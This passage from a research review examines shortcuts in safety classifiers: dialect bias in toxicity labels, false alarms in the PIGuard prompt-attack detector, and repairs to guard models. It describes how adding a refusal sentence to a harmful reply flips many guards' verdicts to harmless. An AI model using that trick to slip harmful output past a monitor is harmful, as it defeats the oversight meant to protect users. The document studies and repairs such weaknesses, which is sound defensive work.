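A dialect is harder to isolate than a swear word because it appears in spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout a text. The labels may also be wrong. If annotators marked friendly tweets as toxic because they misread the dialect, filtering can remove some of those tweets but can't correct their labels. The test tweets have the same problem, so a classifier that correctly passes a friendly tweet may be marked wrong. Garg and colleagues likewise say such repairs have had disappointing results in toxicity detection partly because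 the labels are subjective.

The researchers therefore tried changing some labels. They took dialect tweets labelled toxic and used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite them in the variety of English associated with white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

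Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate on the dialect and the smallest difference between authors, and F1 fell by less than a point. The researchers conclude that correcting labels works better than trying to remove bias from a classifier trained on poor ones. However, every change relabelled a dialect tweet from toxic to harmless, so the classifier would probably have flagged fewer dialect tweets even if the changes were wrong. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen dialect tweets labelled toxic would be a useful control. If the classifier then improved less, that would be stronger evidence that the method had found real labelling errors.

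The rewriting could also have changed more than the dialect, since GPT-3 sometimes dropped a swear word. Zhou and colleagues present the method only as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice. They recommend having speakers of the dialect label the tweets.

### Adding the missing examples

Filtering can't add a combination that the data lacks. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their methods on the Davidson tweets, which were all collected by searching for listed terms. The resulting classifiers behaved so badly that the team used only the Founta data for its main experiments.

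Ghosh and colleagues report that adding varied safe replies to Aegis 2.0 improved its guard's performance. These replies make up about 30% of the dataset's prompt-reply pairs, but none combines a refusal with harmful content, a combination that would directly contradict the refusal shortcut. Researchers could test whether the replies weaken the shortcut anyway by training the guard with and without them, then repeating the insertion test.

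Li and Liu built PIGuard, their prompt-attack detector, by finding its suspicious words automatically:

1. They trained a small language model on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 attacks.
2. They gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so they treated any token that the detector flagged as a sign of bias.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and a language model checked the results.
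4. They added these prompts to the original data and retrained the detector from scratch.

The training data also included 435 attacks that GPT-4o-mini wrote in formats such as emails, tables and web pages. Li and Liu tested each part of the process separately. The table shows the share of texts flagged, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Training method | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
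|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With attacks in new formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With new formats, then fine-tuned on the harmless prompts | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| With new formats and harmless prompts, retrained from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding attacks in new formats improved detection but raised the false alarm rate on NotInject by 11 points, even though the new attacks made up less than 1% of the data. This suggests that fixing one gap in a dataset can strengthen another cue.

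Adding the harmless prompts and retraining cut those false alarms from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly. An older method for reducing shortcuts left a similar share of NotInject sentences flagged (13.3%), but it lowered the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 65.5%.

The improvement on NotInject may overstate how well the method works on other text. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training prompts and the NotInject sentences, using the same instructions and pattern of one to three trigger words, so the retrained detector could have learned that this style of writing is harmless. False alarms on the other harmless prompts fell by only about four points, although those prompts may also contain fewer trigger words. A control could add 1,000 training prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the same way around tokens the detector did not flag. If false alarms on NotInject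 fell just as much, the trigger words would not explain the gain.

Training on matched pairs applies the same idea more strictly. The pilot study did this with activation probes, which were trained on harmful and harmless prompts with shared vocabulary. *SafetyPairs* (2025) does it with images, editing unsafe images only as much as needed to make them safe. Adding the edited images to training sets with 2 to 32 images per class helped simple probes classify unseen images, but the increase in training set size could have helped by itself.

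Some recent studies train the same guard on balanced and unbalanced data, but they balance the labels instead of the cues. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard for Taiwanese users, one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and the other on data with only 7.2% unsafe examples. The second had higher precision, fewer false alarms and slightly lower recall. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard to check the steps of AI agents. Varying the ratio of safe to unsafe outputs sampled during training changed its F1 by 1.92 points, or by 0.74 points when the two labels had suitable weights. A dataset with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples can still have every refusal labelled safe, so these results don't show what happens when a cue is balanced.

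In a test closer to removing a cue, *StepGuard* also retrained its guard without the 186 of 3,000 training examples that involved tools with descriptions closely matching those in the benchmarks. The retrained guard performed about as well, so memorised tool descriptions probably don't explain most of its score.

### Switching off parts of a guard model

A developer who can't retrain a guard may still be able to edit it. Feng and colleagues tried to remove the refusal shortcut from seven released guards by switching off attention heads, which combine information from different words in a text, and neurons, which process the information at each word separately.

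Each head and neuron has a gate set to 1 or 0. Components with a 1 belong to the retained branch, and those with a 0 to the complementary branch. If a guard had five such components with gates of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the retained branch would use all but the third, and the complementary branch would use only the third. The parts of the guard without gates are the same in both branches.

The team looked for gates that would put the shortcut in the complementary branch and everything else in the retained one. For most of the guards, they used two sets of examples:

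- The complementary branch had to reproduce the guard's wrong "harmless" verdicts on up to 300 harmful replies with an added refusal sentence.
- The retained branch had to reproduce the guard's original outputs on 150 unedited replies, half of them refusals and half not.

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning, so for this guard they compared two refusal sentences added to the same reply, one that changed the verdict and one that didn't. A computer then adjusted the gates to minimise

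loss = 10 × retained-branch error + complementary-branch error + 10 × size of the complementary branch.

The last term penalises switching off more components than necessary. The guard's own weights stayed fixed throughout. Finally, the team permanently switched off everything in the complementary branch.

| Guard | Components switched off | Flipped by a refusal sentence, before | Flipped by a refusal sentence, after | Harmful replies caught, before | Harmful replies caught, after |
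|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 8.6% | 37.72% | 2.85% | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 2.7% | 21.71% | 11.70% | 74.1% | 76.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 4.3% | 15.96% | 8.51% | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.09% | 0.35% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.38% | 0.35% | 62.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.9% | 8.87% | 0.35% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.7% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 81.2% | 82.3% |

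The average flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The team had chosen the gates using refusals at the start of a reply, but flips caused by refusals in the middle and at the end also became much less common. On BeaverTails, which was not used to choose the gates, the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they don't show how well the repair works on other wording.

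The guards still seem to recognise refusals, so losing that ability probably doesn't explain why they resist added ones. In the five guards that label refusals, F1 for that task changed by at most 2.11 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and the recognition of real refusals depend on partly separate components.

Some of the improvement may not be specific to the shortcut. The complementary branch learned only from cases where the verdict was wrongly "harmless", so it may have collected components that push the guard towards "harmless" whatever the reply contains. Switching these off would make the guard flag more replies of every kind.

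Several results fit this explanation. Six of the seven guards caught more of the ordinary harmful replies after the edit. The published scores imply that Llama Guard 3 1B also flagged about 168 of 1,406 harmless replies, up from about 79. WildGuard's increase was smaller, from about 29 to 47. In both Llama Guards and both Qwen3Guards, refusal sentences flipped fewer verdicts after the edit than unrelated sentences had flipped before it, so the edit must have reduced more than the effect specific to refusals.

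To separate the two effects, one could lower the unedited guard's threshold until it flagged as many harmless replies as the edited guard, then repeat the insertion test. If the edited guard still had far fewer flips, its greater tendency to flag could not explain the whole improvement.

The team also tested each kind of component separately in WildGuard. Switching off only attention heads left a flip rate of 16.01%. Switching off only neurons reduced the rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful replies, which left fewer correct verdicts to flip. The combined method avoided this drop in detection.

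### Repairs that did not help with new sources

The repairs to PIGuard and WildGuard targeted known cues. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tried to improve activation probes on datasets left out of training, without knowing which cues caused their errors. He tested seven standard methods, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last in the table on Gemma-3-27B.

| Method | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
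|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that its internal features don't reveal the source | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 points |
| Weight each example by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 point |
| Weight each example by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the version |
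| Set 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

As with any reweighting, the weighting methods can't separate the source from the label in datasets that have only one label.

Hiding the source has a different problem, which is that much of the information that identifies the source may also help to detect attacks. Suppose one direction in the activations indicates the source and another indicates an attack. Removing the first leaves the second intact if they are at right angles, but leaves only half its length (sin 30°) if they are 30° apart.

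When each dataset has only one label, some overlap between dataset and label information is unavoidable. LLMail contains only attacks and Enron only harmless emails, so a classifier whose features couldn't distinguish the two datasets couldn't separate the attacks from the harmless emails.

The results of removing the 16 source directions fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that the same directions were misleading for one dataset and useful for the other. Fomin also ran ten controls, each removing 16 random directions, and accuracy changed by only 0.02 points on average. The probe therefore used the source directions, but removing them did more harm than good overall.

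The 0.1-point change from deleting the 14 suspected shortcut features on Llama was also an average of larger changes on individual datasets. AUC rose by 2.8 points on the deepset data and fell by 2.4 points on the jayavibhav data.

Redundant features could explain why the average changed so little. Suppose a probe subtracts one point for each of five signs of a business email: a subject line, a greeting, a signature, a date and a company name. If we delete the feature for subject lines, an email with all five signs scores −4 instead of −5, and the probe still classifies it as harmless. The deletion barely changes the probe's decisions, even though the probe relies entirely on the email format.

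The same result would occur if these features had little to do with the errors on new datasets. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by deleting groups of features that respond to the same property, such as all the features that respond to signs of an email, and comparing the effect with that of deleting equally large groups of other features.

### Known cues and unknown differences between sources

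Known cues are easier to repair partly because researchers can build examples that pair the cue with the opposite label. Li and Liu could write harmless prompts with trigger words, and Feng and colleagues could add refusals to harmful replies. When the shortcut comes from differences between sources, developers often don't know which features to vary, and there may be too many to vary one by one.

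The tests also set different standards for success. A repair aimed at refusals succeeds if added refusals flip fewer of the guard's verdicts, even if the guard still fails on new kinds of harm. Fomin's repairs had to improve accuracy across entire new datasets, where unfamiliar attacks, different label conventions and badly placed thresholds also cause errors, so a repair could remove a real shortcut and still leave most of those errors.

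The added instruction that David and Fomin later tested helped probes on new sources without requiring anyone to identify a cue.
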